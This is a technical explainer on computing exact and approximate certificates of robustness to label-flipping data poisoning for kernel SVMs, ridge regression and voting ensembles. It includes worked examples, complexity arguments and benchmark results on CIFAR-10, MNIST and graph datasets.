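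Their explanation fits the way C enters the constraints, but the comparison behind it is not controlled. The two graphs have different kernels, and the same C can be strong regularisation with one kernel and weak with another. A large C also does not always prevent exact certification. On a graph of political blogs, the solver handled a network with C = 10 and 20 labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues chose one C for each model by cross-validation and do not report solving times for the same model at several values. Measuring those times would be easy and would settle the question.

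For Cora-ML they used an incomplete certificate instead. It finds the lowest possible score of the predicted class and the highest possible score of each other class, treating each as a separate two-class problem. The attacker's flips can differ between these problems, so the bound is valid but may be loose. On Citeseer, where they could compute both certificates, certified accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

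### What the exact certificates found

On two-class Cora-ML, certified accuracy against one flipped training label out of 20 was 79% for APPNP, which spreads its predictions along the graph's links. It was 53% for GraphSAGE, which adds up information from neighbouring nodes, and 23% for an ordinary network that ignores the links.

The six-class Citeseer results cover more labels, but almost no robustness remains at three flips. All four networks use C = 0.0001. GCN is a standard graph network, SGC is the same network without its non-linear step, and the other two add connections that skip layers.

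| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 1 flip | Certified at 2 flips | Certified at 3 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 66.0% | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |
| SGC | 65.3% | 35.3% | 9.3% | 0.7% |
| GCN Skip-α | 63.3% | 20.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| GCN Skip-PC | 66.7% | 20.3% | 0.7% | 0% |

Because the certificate is exact, these losses can actually occur. For 55% of test nodes, flipping one well-chosen label out of 120 makes the infinitely wide GCN's correct prediction wrong, compared with 30% for SGC. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal this difference, since the two models are less than one point apart before the attack and almost 25 points apart after one flip.

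Collective certificates, which allow only one choice of flips for the whole test set, show a different pattern. For GCN on two-class Cora-ML, the share of predictions guaranteed not to change fell from 86% at one flip to 47% at three, stayed at about 42% to 44% from four to six, and dropped to 8% at ten. Sabanayagam and colleagues leave the cause of this plateau open. One possible explanation is that with four to six flips, an attacker may be able to push nearly every node into one class but not reverse both classes at once, so nodes already in that class keep their predictions.

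### A cheap bound that works at every C

There is also a certificate that needs no solver at all. It uses the fact that the SVM objective,

J(f) = ½‖f‖² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·f(xᵢ)),

is strongly convex. If f minimises J, then any other function g has an objective at least ½‖f − g‖² higher.

Let f be the classifier trained on the clean labels and g the one trained after r flips, with objective J̃. Applying the inequality to each objective and adding the results gives

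‖f − g‖² ≤ [J(g) − J̃(g)] + [J̃(f) − J(f)].

The two objectives differ only at the flipped points, so everything else cancels. Flipping a point with margin m changes its hinge loss from max(0, 1 − m) to max(0, 1 + m). The difference between these losses changes at most twice as fast as m. A flipped point i therefore contributes at most 2C·|f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| to the right-hand side, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most 2C·√Qᵢᵢ·‖f − g‖. Adding up r such terms and dividing by ‖f − g‖ gives

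‖f − g‖ ≤ 2rC · maxᵢ √Qᵢᵢ.

One more use of Cauchy–Schwarz, at the test point, turns this into a bound on the score:

|f(t) − g(t)| ≤ 2rC · √Qₜₜ · maxᵢ √Qᵢᵢ.

If |f(t)| is larger than the right-hand side, no set of r label flips can change the prediction. The calculation requires only one score and the diagonal of the kernel matrix.

For example, take a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 and a test point that has 20 positive training points at distance 1 and nothing else nearby. In the small-C regime its score is 12.1C. The bound allows each flip to change the score by 2C, so it certifies six flips. The true limit is nine, because each flip changes the score by only 1.21C.

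The bound can also fail to certify even one flip. In the four-point example at small C, the test point (1,2) has a score of 7C, and the bound on how much one flip can lower it is 8.9C. The worst single flip lowers it by only 6C, and the true certified radius is one for C up to 1/10. The bound is loose because it assumes that the flipped point's feature vector is the longest in the training set and has the same direction as the test point's.

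When C is small, the score and the bound are both proportional to C, so the number of certified flips does not depend on C. At larger C, the bound keeps growing in proportion to C but the score usually does not. At (1,2), the score is 78% of the one-flip bound for small C, 28% at C = 1 and 19% at C = 3. The classifier stops changing at C = 3, so the percentage then falls in proportion to 1/C.

There is a ceiling on what this method can prove for any dataset. At the optimum, ‖f‖² equals the sum of the dual variables minus C times the total hinge loss, so it is at most nC. The score at t is therefore at most √Qₜₜ·√(nC), and the number of certified flips must be less than

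½·√(n/C) / maxᵢ √Qᵢᵢ.

With a Gaussian kernel and 1,000 labels, the method can certify at most 158 flips at C = 0.01, at most 15 at C = 1 and at most one at C = 100. From C = 250 upwards it cannot certify any. These are limits of the proof technique, so the classifier itself may be more robust. In the three-point example at C = 10, the bound allows one flip to move the score by 20, but the flip leaves the score unchanged.

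### Is the problem NP-hard?

LabelCert is slow on large problems, but that doesn't rule out a faster exact method. Solving MILPs is NP-hard in general, and Gosch and colleagues note that even two-level problems with linear objectives at both levels are NP-hard. Particular families of such problems can still be easy, as the small-C regime shows.

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest hardness proof. Its attacker knows the victim will use a linear classifier but not how the victim will train it. The attack succeeds if at least one linear classifier fits all the training labels after the flips and gives the test point the class the attacker wants. The paper proves that deciding whether an attack can succeed with fewer than a given number of flips is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method for deciding this is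 known.

The proof translates the vertex cover problem into label flipping. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge, and finding the smallest one is a classic NP-hard problem. The translation uses one feature per vertex and one extra feature:

- Each vertex becomes a negative training point, with a 1 in its own feature and 0 elsewhere.
- Each edge becomes a positive training point, with a 1 in the features of its two ends and in the extra feature.
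- The test point has a 1 only in the extra feature, and the attacker wants it to be negative.

To make the test point negative, the extra feature needs a negative weight. A vertex whose label is not flipped also needs a negative weight. If neither end of an edge is flipped, the edge's score is a sum of three negative weights, so it cannot be positive as its label requires. For every edge, the attacker must therefore flip the edge or at least one of its ends. Flipping an end instead of the edge never takes more flips, so the smallest successful attack has the same size as the smallest vertex cover.

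This argument works only for a classifier without a bias term, but the paper's definition allows one. With every weight equal to 2 and a bias of −3, vertices score −1, edges score 3 and the test point scores −1, so the attacker wins without flipping any labels. Adding enough copies of the all-zero input with positive labels fixes this, because it stops the bias from being negative.

The theorem does not show that certifying an SVM at a fixed C is NP-hard, because an SVM returns one particular classifier and the attacker cannot choose among every classifier that fits the labels. For example, the smallest vertex cover of a triangle has two vertices. After the attacker flips the labels for those two vertices, the weights (3, 3, −1, −1) fit all six training points and make the test point negative, so the attack succeeds by Gupta and colleagues' definition. An SVM without a bias term, trained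 on the same flipped labels with a large C, has weights (1, 1, −1, 1). It also fits every label, but it gives the test point a score of +1.

At small C, the hardness disappears. The vertex points have zero similarity to the test point, so flipping their labels doesn't change its score. The score is C times the number of edges, so the attacker only has to flip more than half of the edge labels and doesn't need to find a vertex cover. A hardness proof for SVMs would have to use a C above the small-C threshold and account for the specific classifier that training selects.

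*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) describes the search for the worst label flips against an SVM as an NP-hard subset selection problem. It compares seven attack strategies and illustrates them with 20 flips among 200 training labels. But the attacker in that paper wants to raise the overall error rather than change one chosen prediction, so a separate proof is needed to establish whether certifying a single prediction is NP-hard at a fixed C above the threshold.

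### RobustRange: bounds for any classifier that fits

Gupta and colleagues also built a tool, RobustRange, that computes lower and upper bounds on the smallest number of flips in their setting. For the lower bound, it splits the training set into parts and solves a small MILP for each to find how many flips that part needs. A classifier that fits the whole altered set also fits every part, so the sum of these counts can't exceed the true number. For the upper bound, it adds many copies of the test point with the attacker's label and trains a linear classifier. If that classifier gives the test point the attacker's label, flipping every training label it gets wrong is a successful attack.

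They ran it on 15 datasets with between 1,335 and 80,136 training points. On average, the upper bound took under two minutes per test point and the lower bound under four. The last column below shows how often a classifier retrained on the flipped labels predicted the attacker's class.

| Dataset | Training points | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
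| Handwritten digits, 4 or 0 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 | 98% |
| Emo, text | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 | 97% |
| Census Income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

RobustRange can handle far larger training sets than LabelCert, but its lower and upper bounds are usually far apart. The average lower bound was below one flip on 11 of the 15 datasets, so it certifies almost no robustness for most of their test points. On Census Income, the median lower bound was zero, although 5% of test points had lower bounds above 500.

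The last column shows that the choice of classifier matters. On the digits, flipping about 11 labels was enough for some linear classifier to fit the data and predict the attacker's class, but training usually found a different classifier. An SVM could therefore be much more robust than the upper bound suggests.

The lower bound does not carry over to an SVM either, because an SVM with a small C may not fit its training labels. Any classifier that has no bias term and fits the four-point data must put (2,−2) in the negative class, so an attacker in Gupta and colleagues' setting would need at least one flip to move this point to the positive class. At small C, the SVM puts it there with no flips.

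### Altered features and gradient training

LabelCert builds on an earlier MILP certificate by Gosch and colleagues for an attacker who changes the features of training points but not their labels. Since the labels are known, the 2n switches are the only binary variables in that program. But the kernel matrix is unknown, and the constraints contain products of a dual variable and a kernel entry. Both factors can take any value in a range, so LabelCert's exact treatment of products would not work.

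QPCert first calculates how far each kernel entry can move under the attack. It then lets the product of αⱼ and each entry take any value between αⱼ times the entry's lower limit and αⱼ times its upper limit. This ignores that all the entries come from the same altered features, so the certificate is incomplete. Since αⱼ can be as large as C, the range allowed for each product can grow with C. Compared with actual attacks, the certificate was tight for small changes to the features and looser for large ones.

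Certifying a node typically took between a few seconds and a minute on two-class Cora-ML and synthetic graphs, but up to ten hours on seven-class Cora-ML. To shorten solving times, Gosch and colleagues used the smallest C whose validation accuracy was within one standard deviation of the best. They also varied C on the synthetic graphs and found that it had little effect on accuracy but could strongly affect certified robustness. Because the certificate is incomplete, some of that effect may come from a tighter bound at certain values of C.

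All of these SVM certificates assume that training reaches the exact optimum. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) instead encodes every gradient step of a training run as constraints. Some of these constraints are quadratic because they multiply the weights at each step by quantities that the attacker can alter. The guarantee holds for one set of starting weights and one order of the training data.

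They tested the method on models with a single linear layer. On a synthetic dataset of 100 training points, with a one-hour limit, the solver could prove it had found the worst attack only for budgets of fewer than six label flips. For larger budgets, the bound it had reached by the time limit was still a valid, though incomplete, certificate. They train with the hinge loss and no norm penalty, so C does not appear in the problem. Instead, the number and size of the gradient steps limit how far the weights can move.

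## Why does the label-flip certificate become easy to compute when C is small?

When C is small, every dual variable stays at C after retraining on flipped labels, so each flip only reverses the sign of one term in the score. The attacker's best choice is to flip the labels with the largest terms, and sorting the terms identifies them.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues call this method ScaLabelCert. Like LabelCert, it is exact.

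### Sorting the contributions

Define the contribution of training point i to the prediction at test point t as

aᵢ = sign(f(t)) · yᵢ · Qₜᵢ.

A positive contribution supports the current prediction and a negative one opposes it. The factor C multiplies every term, so we can drop it. The contributions add up to a positive total S. If the attacker flips the labels in a set F, each of their contributions changes sign and the total becomes

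S − 2·Σ aᵢ, summed over the points in F.

The prediction changes when this is negative, so the attacker needs a set of labels whose contributions add up to more than S/2. The smallest such set comes from a greedy algorithm:

1. Compute the n contributions and their total S.
2. Sort them from largest to smallest.
3. Add them up from the top until the running total exceeds S/2.
4. If this takes k contributions, the attacker needs k flips and the certified radius is k − 1.

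Here are the contributions for the four-point example at the test point (1,2):

| Training point | Label | Similarity to (1,2) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | + | 3 | 3 |
| (2,0) | + | 2 | 2 |
| (1,−1) | − | −1 | 1 |
| (−1,0) | − | −1 | 1 |

The total is 7, so the attacker must flip labels whose contributions add up to more than 3.5 to make it negative. The largest contribution is 3, so one flip is not enough. The two largest add up to 5, and flipping both labels changes the total to 7 − 2 × 5 = −3. The certified radius is therefore one at every C up to 1/10, the threshold that holds for all labellings.

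The algorithm finds the smallest set of labels whose flipping changes the prediction. Flipping the k labels it picks changes the prediction because their contributions add up to more than S/2. Any smaller set of m labels fails because its contributions add up to at most the sum of the m largest. That sum is at most S/2, since otherwise the algorithm would have stopped at m.

The algorithm always finds an attack, because the positive contributions alone add up to at least S, so the running total passes S/2 before the algorithm reaches any negative ones. The k largest contributions average at least S/n, so flipping any k above n/2 is enough. No prediction can therefore have a certified radius above n/2, and only a test point whose contributions are nearly equal comes close to that limit.

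Sorting takes time proportional to n log n, and the other steps take time proportional to n. Sorting 50,000 labels takes roughly 780,000 comparisons. A single sort also gives the radius directly, whereas LabelCert checks one budget at a time.

If the flipped contributions add up to exactly S/2, the new score is zero and has no sign. At the test point (0,1), the four contributions are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so one flip can bring the score to exactly zero. The definition that Mohgaonkar and colleagues use counts a misclassification only when the score is negative, so the radius is one. Sabanayagam and colleagues count a zero score as a misclassification in their code, so the radius is zero. For a test point with 20 equal contributions, the radius is ten under the first convention and nine under the second. Exact ties should be rare with real-valued features, but counting them as successful attacks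 is the safer convention.

### Several classes

With one SVM per class and a small enough C, the score for a class is C times the test point's total similarity to that class's training points, minus C times its total similarity to all the others. These two totals add up to the same amount for every class, so the classifier predicts the class whose training points have the largest total similarity to the test point.

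A label flip now moves one training point's similarity from one class total to another. Suppose that a test point has these similarities to five training points:

| Class | Similarities | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 3, 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The prediction is class 1. To find the certified radius, ScaLabelCert takes each rival class in turn and asks how many flips it needs to overtake the predicted class. The useful flips are the ones that narrow the gap between the two:

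| Current label | Similarity Q | Best new label | Gap narrows by |
|---|---|---|---|
| predicted class | positive | rival | 2Q |
| rival | negative | predicted class | 2\|Q\| |
| another class | positive | rival | Q |
| another class | negative | predicted class | \|Q\| |

For each rival class, the algorithm sorts the training points by how much flipping their labels can narrow the gap, then flips labels, starting with the largest effect, until the gap closes. The proof of optimality is the same as with two classes. Checking every rival takes time proportional to K·n log n for K classes and n training points. The certified radius is one less than the smallest number of flips needed for any rival.

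This seems incomplete, because a rival class needs a higher total than every other class to win, not just the predicted one. In the example, relabelling one of class 1's points as class 3 changes the totals to 3, 5 and 4. Class 3 now has a higher total than class 1, but class 2 wins. Making class 3 win takes two flips.

Ignoring the other classes still gives the correct radius. Suppose m is the smallest number of flips that lets any rival overtake the predicted class. Those m flips change the prediction, even if a third class wins. Any attack that changes the prediction must put the new winner ahead of the old one, so it needs at least m flips. In the example, m is one, whether we count the flip that lets class 3 overtake the predicted class or the one that makes class 2 win directly.

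### Questions that stay hard

An attacker may want one particular wrong answer, such as "legitimate" for a certain spam email. The number of label flips needed to force a specific class also matters when several classifiers vote, because switching a vote to the runner-up can help the attacker more than switching it to another class. The shortcut gives only a lower bound on this number, since the target class has to outscore every other class at once.

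ScaLabelCert gets an upper bound by constructing an attack. At each step it finds the class that is ahead, flips the label that brings the target closest to the lead, and recalculates. It stops when the target wins, and its worst-case running time is proportional to n². For class 3 in the example, the lower bound is one flip and the upper bound is two, which is the true answer.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues state that the exact problem is NP-hard, but they do not prove it. Whether it is hard depends on the kernel. If no similarity is negative, the problem is the same as bribing voters in a weighted election, with each training point as a voter, its similarity as the weight of its vote, and its label as the candidate it votes for. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra showed in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (2006) that the smallest number of bribes that makes a chosen candidate win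 can be found in polynomial time.

Their algorithm tries different caps on the total that any rival may keep. For each cap, it moves each rival's heaviest votes to the chosen candidate until no rival exceeds the cap. If the candidate is still below the cap, the algorithm moves the heaviest remaining votes as well. It only needs to check the few caps that a rival can reach by losing its heaviest votes. With a cap of 3 in the example, moving one vote each from classes 1 and 2 lets class 3 win with two flips. Similarities under a Gaussian kernel are always positive, so an SVM with that kernel and a small C also has an exact, polynomial-time certificate for specific classes.

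Negative similarities, which a linear kernel can produce, make the problem hard. Suppose the target class has five training points with similarities −3, −3, −2, −2 and −2, which total −12. Two rival classes each have eleven points with a similarity of 0.5, which total 5.5. An attacker with only five flips has to relabel all five of the target's points, which raises the target's total to 0. For both rivals' totals to fall below 0, each rival must receive points whose similarities sum to −6 or less. The attacker therefore has to split the numbers 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 into two groups with equal sums.

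That is easy for five numbers, but deciding whether a long list can be split this way is NP-complete. Faliszewski and colleagues show that it stays NP-complete even if no number on the list is much smaller than the average. This matters because the rivals' positive similarities have to be small compared with the numbers on the list, and very small numbers on the list would require a huge training set.

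Collective certificates, which allow one choice of flips for the whole test set, also remain hard to compute at small C. A flip that pushes one test point towards the boundary may push another away from it, so no single ordering of the labels works for every test point. Maximum coverage, the NP-hard problem of picking r sets to cover as many elements as possible, is a special case. Each set corresponds to a training point and each element to a test point, with features chosen so that flipping a label changes exactly the predictions for the elements in its set. A small C still shrinks the mixed-integer program considerably, because it removes the binary variables that track each training point's margin and leaves only one per training label and one per test point.

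### Ridge regression at any λ

Kernel ridge regression does not need strong regularisation for the greedy method to work, because at every λ its score Qₜ(Q + λI)⁻¹y is linear in the labels, meaning that each label has a fixed weight. We can therefore compute one effective weight per training point,

q = (Q + λI)⁻¹Qₜ,

and write the score as Σᵢ yᵢqᵢ. Replacing Qₜᵢ with qᵢ in the greedy algorithm gives an exact certificate at every λ.

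The weights change with λ, so the certified radius can change too. The table shows how much each of the four training points contributes to the prediction at the test point (10,3). Every classifier shown assigns this test point to the positive class.

| Classifier | (2,0) | (1,1) | (1,−1) | (−1,0) | Total | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 2.50 | 2.25 | −0.25 | 1.25 | 5.75 | 1 |
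| Ridge, λ = 8 | 1.33 | 0.97 | −0.37 | 0.67 | 2.60 | 0 |
| SVM with C ≤ 1/10, divided by C | 20 | 13 | −7 | 10 | 36 | 0 |

At λ = 1, the largest contribution is less than half the total, so the attacker needs two flips. Once λ exceeds 5.5, the point (2,0) alone contributes more than half, and one flip is enough. Stronger regularisation makes this prediction less robust because a training point far from the origin comes to dominate the sum. A certificate can therefore be fast to compute and still have a small radius.

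The method for several classes extends to ridge regression in the same way, but the polynomial-time result for specific classes does not, because the effective weights can be negative even when every kernel similarity is positive.

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues had already used the fact that a least-squares prediction is linear in the labels, in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020). They certified a different classifier, which takes a majority vote among least-squares classifiers trained on many copies of the training set with randomly flipped labels. Linearity let them bound the vote's outcome with a formula instead of training thousands of classifiers. Their certificate is incomplete and covers only the voting classifier. Sorting the contributions would have given an exact certificate for the underlying least-squares classifier.

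### What the certificates cost

Ridge regression can use any λ, but it requires much more computation. Vitale, Meanti and colleagues (2026) report in *BLOKS* that an exact solution takes time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n². Iterative solvers avoid the n³ step, but each iteration on the full problem still takes time proportional to n².

Certification takes more computation than ordinary prediction. Prediction requires solving a single system of equations for the whole training set, and the solution is reused for every test point. The certificate requires a separate set of effective weights for each test point, which takes about n² operations to compute even after the matrix has been factorised.

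A small-C SVM needs only the n similarities between the test point and the training points. The threshold for C depends on the row sums of the full kernel matrix, but every C below it gives the same classifier, so any value known to be small enough will do. No row sum can exceed n times the largest diagonal entry, so C can be set to 1 divided by that product. For a Gaussian kernel, this is 1/n. The row sums are needed only to check whether a C chosen for some other reason is below the threshold.

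| Classifier | Computed once | Computed for each test point |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, C below the threshold | diagonal of the kernel matrix | n similarities and a sort |
| Kernel ridge regression | kernel matrix (n² entries), factorised in n³ time | n² operations and a sort |
| Ridge regression on k features | about nk² + k³ operations | nk operations and a sort |
| SVM, any C | kernel matrix (n² entries) | a mixed-integer program with 3n binary variables |

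All four certificates are exact, and only the last can take exponential time.

For large datasets, the amount of computation ridge regression needs depends heavily on the kernel. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, report that computing the kernel for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, takes less than one GPU minute with a Gaussian kernel and around 300 GPU hours with the kernel of a deep convolutional network. By spreading the work over many machines, they ran kernel regression on up to five million examples, which requires storing a kernel of about 100 terabytes.

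Mohgaonkar and colleagues considered the full training kernel too computationally demanding for CIFAR-10 and the ten-class MNIST task. Without splitting the data, they certified ridge regression only on telling the digit 1 from 7. This was a practical choice rather than a hard limit. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and Adlam and colleagues say systems of about that size are close to the largest a standard CPU can solve.

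The saving in kernel computation is also proportionally smaller when one certifies the whole test set. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a small-C SVM needs 500 million similarities between test and training images. Ridge regression needs those plus 1.25 billion distinct entries for the training kernel, or 3.5 times as many in total. That ratio matters most when the kernel is slow to compute, while with a fast kernel the main saving comes from not solving the equations.

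Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the n × n matrix by working with k explicit features. For the digits 1 and 7 they had 13,007 training images and 50 features, so they inverted a 50 × 50 matrix instead of one with 169 million entries. The same shortcut works for the exact certificate, because both methods give the same effective weights. It should also work for the network that Mohgaonkar and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. That network has one hidden layer and no non-linear activation, so its neural tangent kernel is essentially a linear kernel on the input features.

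The Nyström method builds an approximate classifier from m of the n training points. Its solution is still linear in the labels, so sorting gives an exact certificate for the approximate classifier. If the conjugate gradient method, which Vitale and colleagues use, is stopped early, a flip can change the weights because the method's steps depend on the labels. Running it on each test point's similarities instead of on the labels avoids this, but requires one run per test point.

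### Why sorting fails above the threshold

Sorting requires a score that is linear in the labels, and an SVM's score may not be linear in them when C is above the threshold. One could still sort the contributions yᵢαᵢQₜᵢ using the trained dual variables, but the result would not be a certificate.

Suppose the kernel is linear and there are four training points with positive labels, three at x = 1 and one at x = 4. At C = 10, training gives w = 1. The point at 4 is far beyond its margin, so its dual variable is zero. The other three can share the weight equally, and each contributes 1/3 to the score of a test point at x = 1. Sorting these contributions suggests that the attacker needs two flips and that the point at 4 is harmless. But if the attacker flips the label at 4, retraining gives w = −0.25 and the prediction changes, so a certificate based on sorting would be wrong even for one flip.

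At C = 1/28 or below, the contributions are 4, 1, 1 and 1 (leaving out the factor C). The point at 4 supplies more than half the total, so the greedy method correctly finds that one flip is enough.

Sorting can also err in the other direction. In the four-point example at C = 3, no single flip changes the prediction for the test point (1,2), but sorting suggests that one would. The test point has a score of 5, of which the training point (−1,0) contributes 3, so reversing that term would change the score to −1. Retraining after this flip instead gives the weights (0.5, 1.5) and a score of 3.5, because (2,0), which had no influence before, now gets a dual variable of 2.5.

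In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) show how often this kind of error occurs on real data. They used logistic regression, whose score is not linear in the labels either. Their algorithm estimates how much relabelling each training point would change the predicted probability, sorts the estimates and adds them up until the total should be enough to change the prediction. It takes well under a second per test point.

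They then retrained on the new labels to check whether the prediction changed. It did in 51% to 87% of the cases where the algorithm had found a set of labels to flip, depending on the dataset and features. Each success is a real attack, so it puts an upper limit on the number of flips that the prediction can withstand. But the estimates cannot rule out a smaller attack, and when the algorithm finds no set, as for 39% of test points on a loan dataset, this does not prove the prediction is robust.

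## How many label flips can strongly regularised classifiers withstand in practice?

On CIFAR-10, some predictions of a single strongly regularised SVM provably survive 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training set. For a typical test image, the best certificates cover a few hundred flips. These numbers depend heavily on the image features and the regularisation strength.

### One SVM on the whole training set

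Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested their greedy certificate on CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images), MNIST (60,000) and the MNIST digits 1 and 7 (13,007). Instead of raw pixels, they used features from networks trained without labels, so flipping labels cannot change the features. The CIFAR-10 features came from SimCLR, which learns to match altered copies of the same image, and the MNIST features came from RotNet, which learns to recognise how far an image has been rotated.

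The SVMs used neural tangent kernels of shallow networks. The network for CIFAR-10 had one hidden layer and no non-linear activation, and the network for MNIST had one convolutional layer. C was below the small-C threshold, so each SVM was a kernel-mean classifier.

On CIFAR-10, this SVM kept some certified accuracy at up to 1,000 label flips. The earlier method, a voting ensemble, certified no test image beyond 500 flips. Part of the difference arises because a voting ensemble can certify at most half as many flips as it has members, and the largest CIFAR-10 ensemble had 1,000 members.

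Mohgaonkar and colleagues also compared their greedy certificate with an older one by Sosnin and others, which bounds how far label flips can move a network's weights during gradient training. They applied the older method to a linear layer trained for two epochs on the same CIFAR-10 features. The greedy certificate guaranteed much higher accuracy at every setting they tried. The two classifiers differed, but loose bounds in the older method probably explain most of the gap.

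These results don't show that lowering C made the SVM more robust. Every C below the threshold gives the same classifier, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified no SVM above the threshold, where no exact certificate scales to 50,000 labels. Ridge regression allows a comparison across regularisation strengths because its certificate is exact at every λ. Mohgaonkar and colleagues mostly tested ridge regression in ensembles, to keep the kernel matrices small.

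### Voting over separate parts of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced the ensemble method in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. They split the training set into k parts, train one classifier on the labels in each part, and combine the classifiers' predictions by vote. Each label belongs to exactly one part, so one flip can change at most one vote. They sort the images by pixel values before assigning them to parts, so the split does not depend on the labels. All the classifiers share features learned from the full set of unlabelled images.

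Suppose 1,000 members vote on an image, with 700 votes for "cat", 200 for "dog" and 100 for other classes. Moving one vote from "cat" to "dog" narrows the lead of 500 by two. After 250 such changes the two classes are tied, so if ties go to "cat", the certified radius is 250. The proof uses only the vote counts and assumes that a single label flip can change any vote. With k members, even a unanimous vote therefore has a certified radius of at most k/2.

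| Dataset | Parts | Labels per part | Highest possible radius | Median certified flips | Clean accuracy of ensemble | Average accuracy of one member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 25 | 25 | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 125 | 124 | 90.3% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 500 | 392 | 89.0% | 75.8% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 600 | 485 | 95.6% | 80.8% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 1,500 | 645 | 93.9% | 57.7% |

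With 50 parts, the median equals the highest possible radius, so the ensemble's true robustness could be much greater. More parts would raise this limit but give each member fewer labels, which makes the members less accurate and the votes closer.

### Pricing each vote

Mohgaonkar and colleagues' method, EnsembleCert, drops the assumption that one flip changes a vote. For each member and each class, it computes how many labels the attacker must flip in that member's part of the training data to make the member vote for that class.

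Suppose that seven ensemble members split five to two, and that changing the five majority votes takes 1, 4, 6, 9 and 12 label flips respectively. The attacker has to change two of these votes, which takes at least 1 + 4 = 5 flips, so the certified radius is four. Counting votes alone would give a radius of one. EnsembleCert's radius is never smaller than the one from vote counting, because changing a vote always takes at least one flip.

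With more than two classes, it may take fewer flips to make a member vote for a third class than for the rival. The leader then loses a vote but the rival doesn't gain one, so the lead narrows by one instead of two. Finding the combination of vote changes that closes the lead with the fewest flips is a form of the knapsack problem. This can be hard when the numbers are large, but here the lead cannot exceed the number of members, and dynamic programming solves the problem in time proportional to the square of that number for each rival class. As with a single classifier, it is enough to find the fewest flips that let any rival overtake the current winner.

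The greedy method gives only lower and upper bounds on the number of label flips needed to change a vote to a specific class. Mohgaonkar and colleagues ran EnsembleCert with both bounds and got almost the same medians. On CIFAR-10, certification took about five seconds per test image with 50 parts and just under two minutes with 500.

### How λ changes the number of certified flips

For ridge regression, the effect of splitting the data depends on λ. These are median certified flips, counting only correctly classified test images:

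| Dataset | λ | Few parts | Many parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 219 (10 parts) | 173 (1,000 parts) |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 356 (12 parts) | 82 (1,200 parts) |

At λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the median instead rises almost in proportion to the number of parts. The effect reverses somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5. The turning point differs between datasets, as expected, because the effect of λ depends on the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix.

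The ten-part ensembles provide the clearest evidence in these experiments that stronger regularisation increases robustness to label flips. With ten parts, vote counting alone can certify at most five flips, and at λ = 0.01 the members' own certificates added little to that. At λ = 100 the median number of certified flips was 219. The lower and upper bounds nearly coincide, so a looser bound at low λ cannot explain such a large difference.

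The reversal is easier to understand as a product: the attacker's cost is roughly the number of votes to change times the price of each vote. Suppose that the attacker has to change 20% of the votes, and compare two kinds of member, using invented prices and 50,000 labels:

| Parts | Labels per part | Votes to change | Total flips if each vote costs 1 flip | Total flips if each vote costs 2% of the part's labels |
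|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 2 | 2 | 200 |
| 100 | 500 | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Members with a low λ are close to the fourth column. They follow individual labels closely, so a few flips can change a vote even when the part is large. Splitting the data helps them because the attacker has to change more votes. The small-C SVM is closer to the last column. Its score is a sum over all the labels in a part, so the number of flips needed to change a vote grows with the size of the part. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that its median barely changed with the number of parts on CIFAR-10 and on the digits 1 and 7, until the parts became so small that one flip could change a vote. On full MNIST, though, the median fell sharply at first and then levelled off.

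For the total to fall as the number of parts grows, the members must also become less accurate or agree less often, so that the attacker needs to change a smaller share of the votes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that deep partitioning limits members that are already robust. Another cause may be that they compared ensembles at the same λ. The largest eigenvalues of a kernel matrix grow roughly in proportion to the number of training points, so regularisation at λ = 100 is about 100 times stronger relative to the kernel with 50 labels than with 5,000.

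Members trained on 50 labels may therefore be over-regularised. Near the kernel-mean limit, each class's score is a sum over its training points, so if most similarities are positive, a member whose part happens to contain eight cats and three dogs will tend to vote "cat". Choosing λ separately for each part size would show how much of the decline comes from splitting and how much from excessive regularisation.

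### Is it better not to split the data?

In Mohgaonkar and colleagues' experiments, a single classifier trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of classifier. For ridge regression on the digits 1 and 7, the single classifier still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at the budget where the accuracy of the best ensemble, which had ten parts, had dropped to zero.

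This is a good reason not to split data automatically, but partition ensembles are not obsolete. Levine and Feizi reached medians of 392 flips on CIFAR-10 and 645 on MNIST, compared with 219 and 356 for the ridge ensemble. Their medians are also a stricter measure because they cover the whole test set, including misclassified images. Both groups used the same CIFAR-10 features, so the gap on that dataset must come from the classifiers and the number of parts. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi's ordinary linear classifiers reached 392 flips and ridge regression at λ = 100 reached 173, which fits the suspicion that λ was too large for such small parts.

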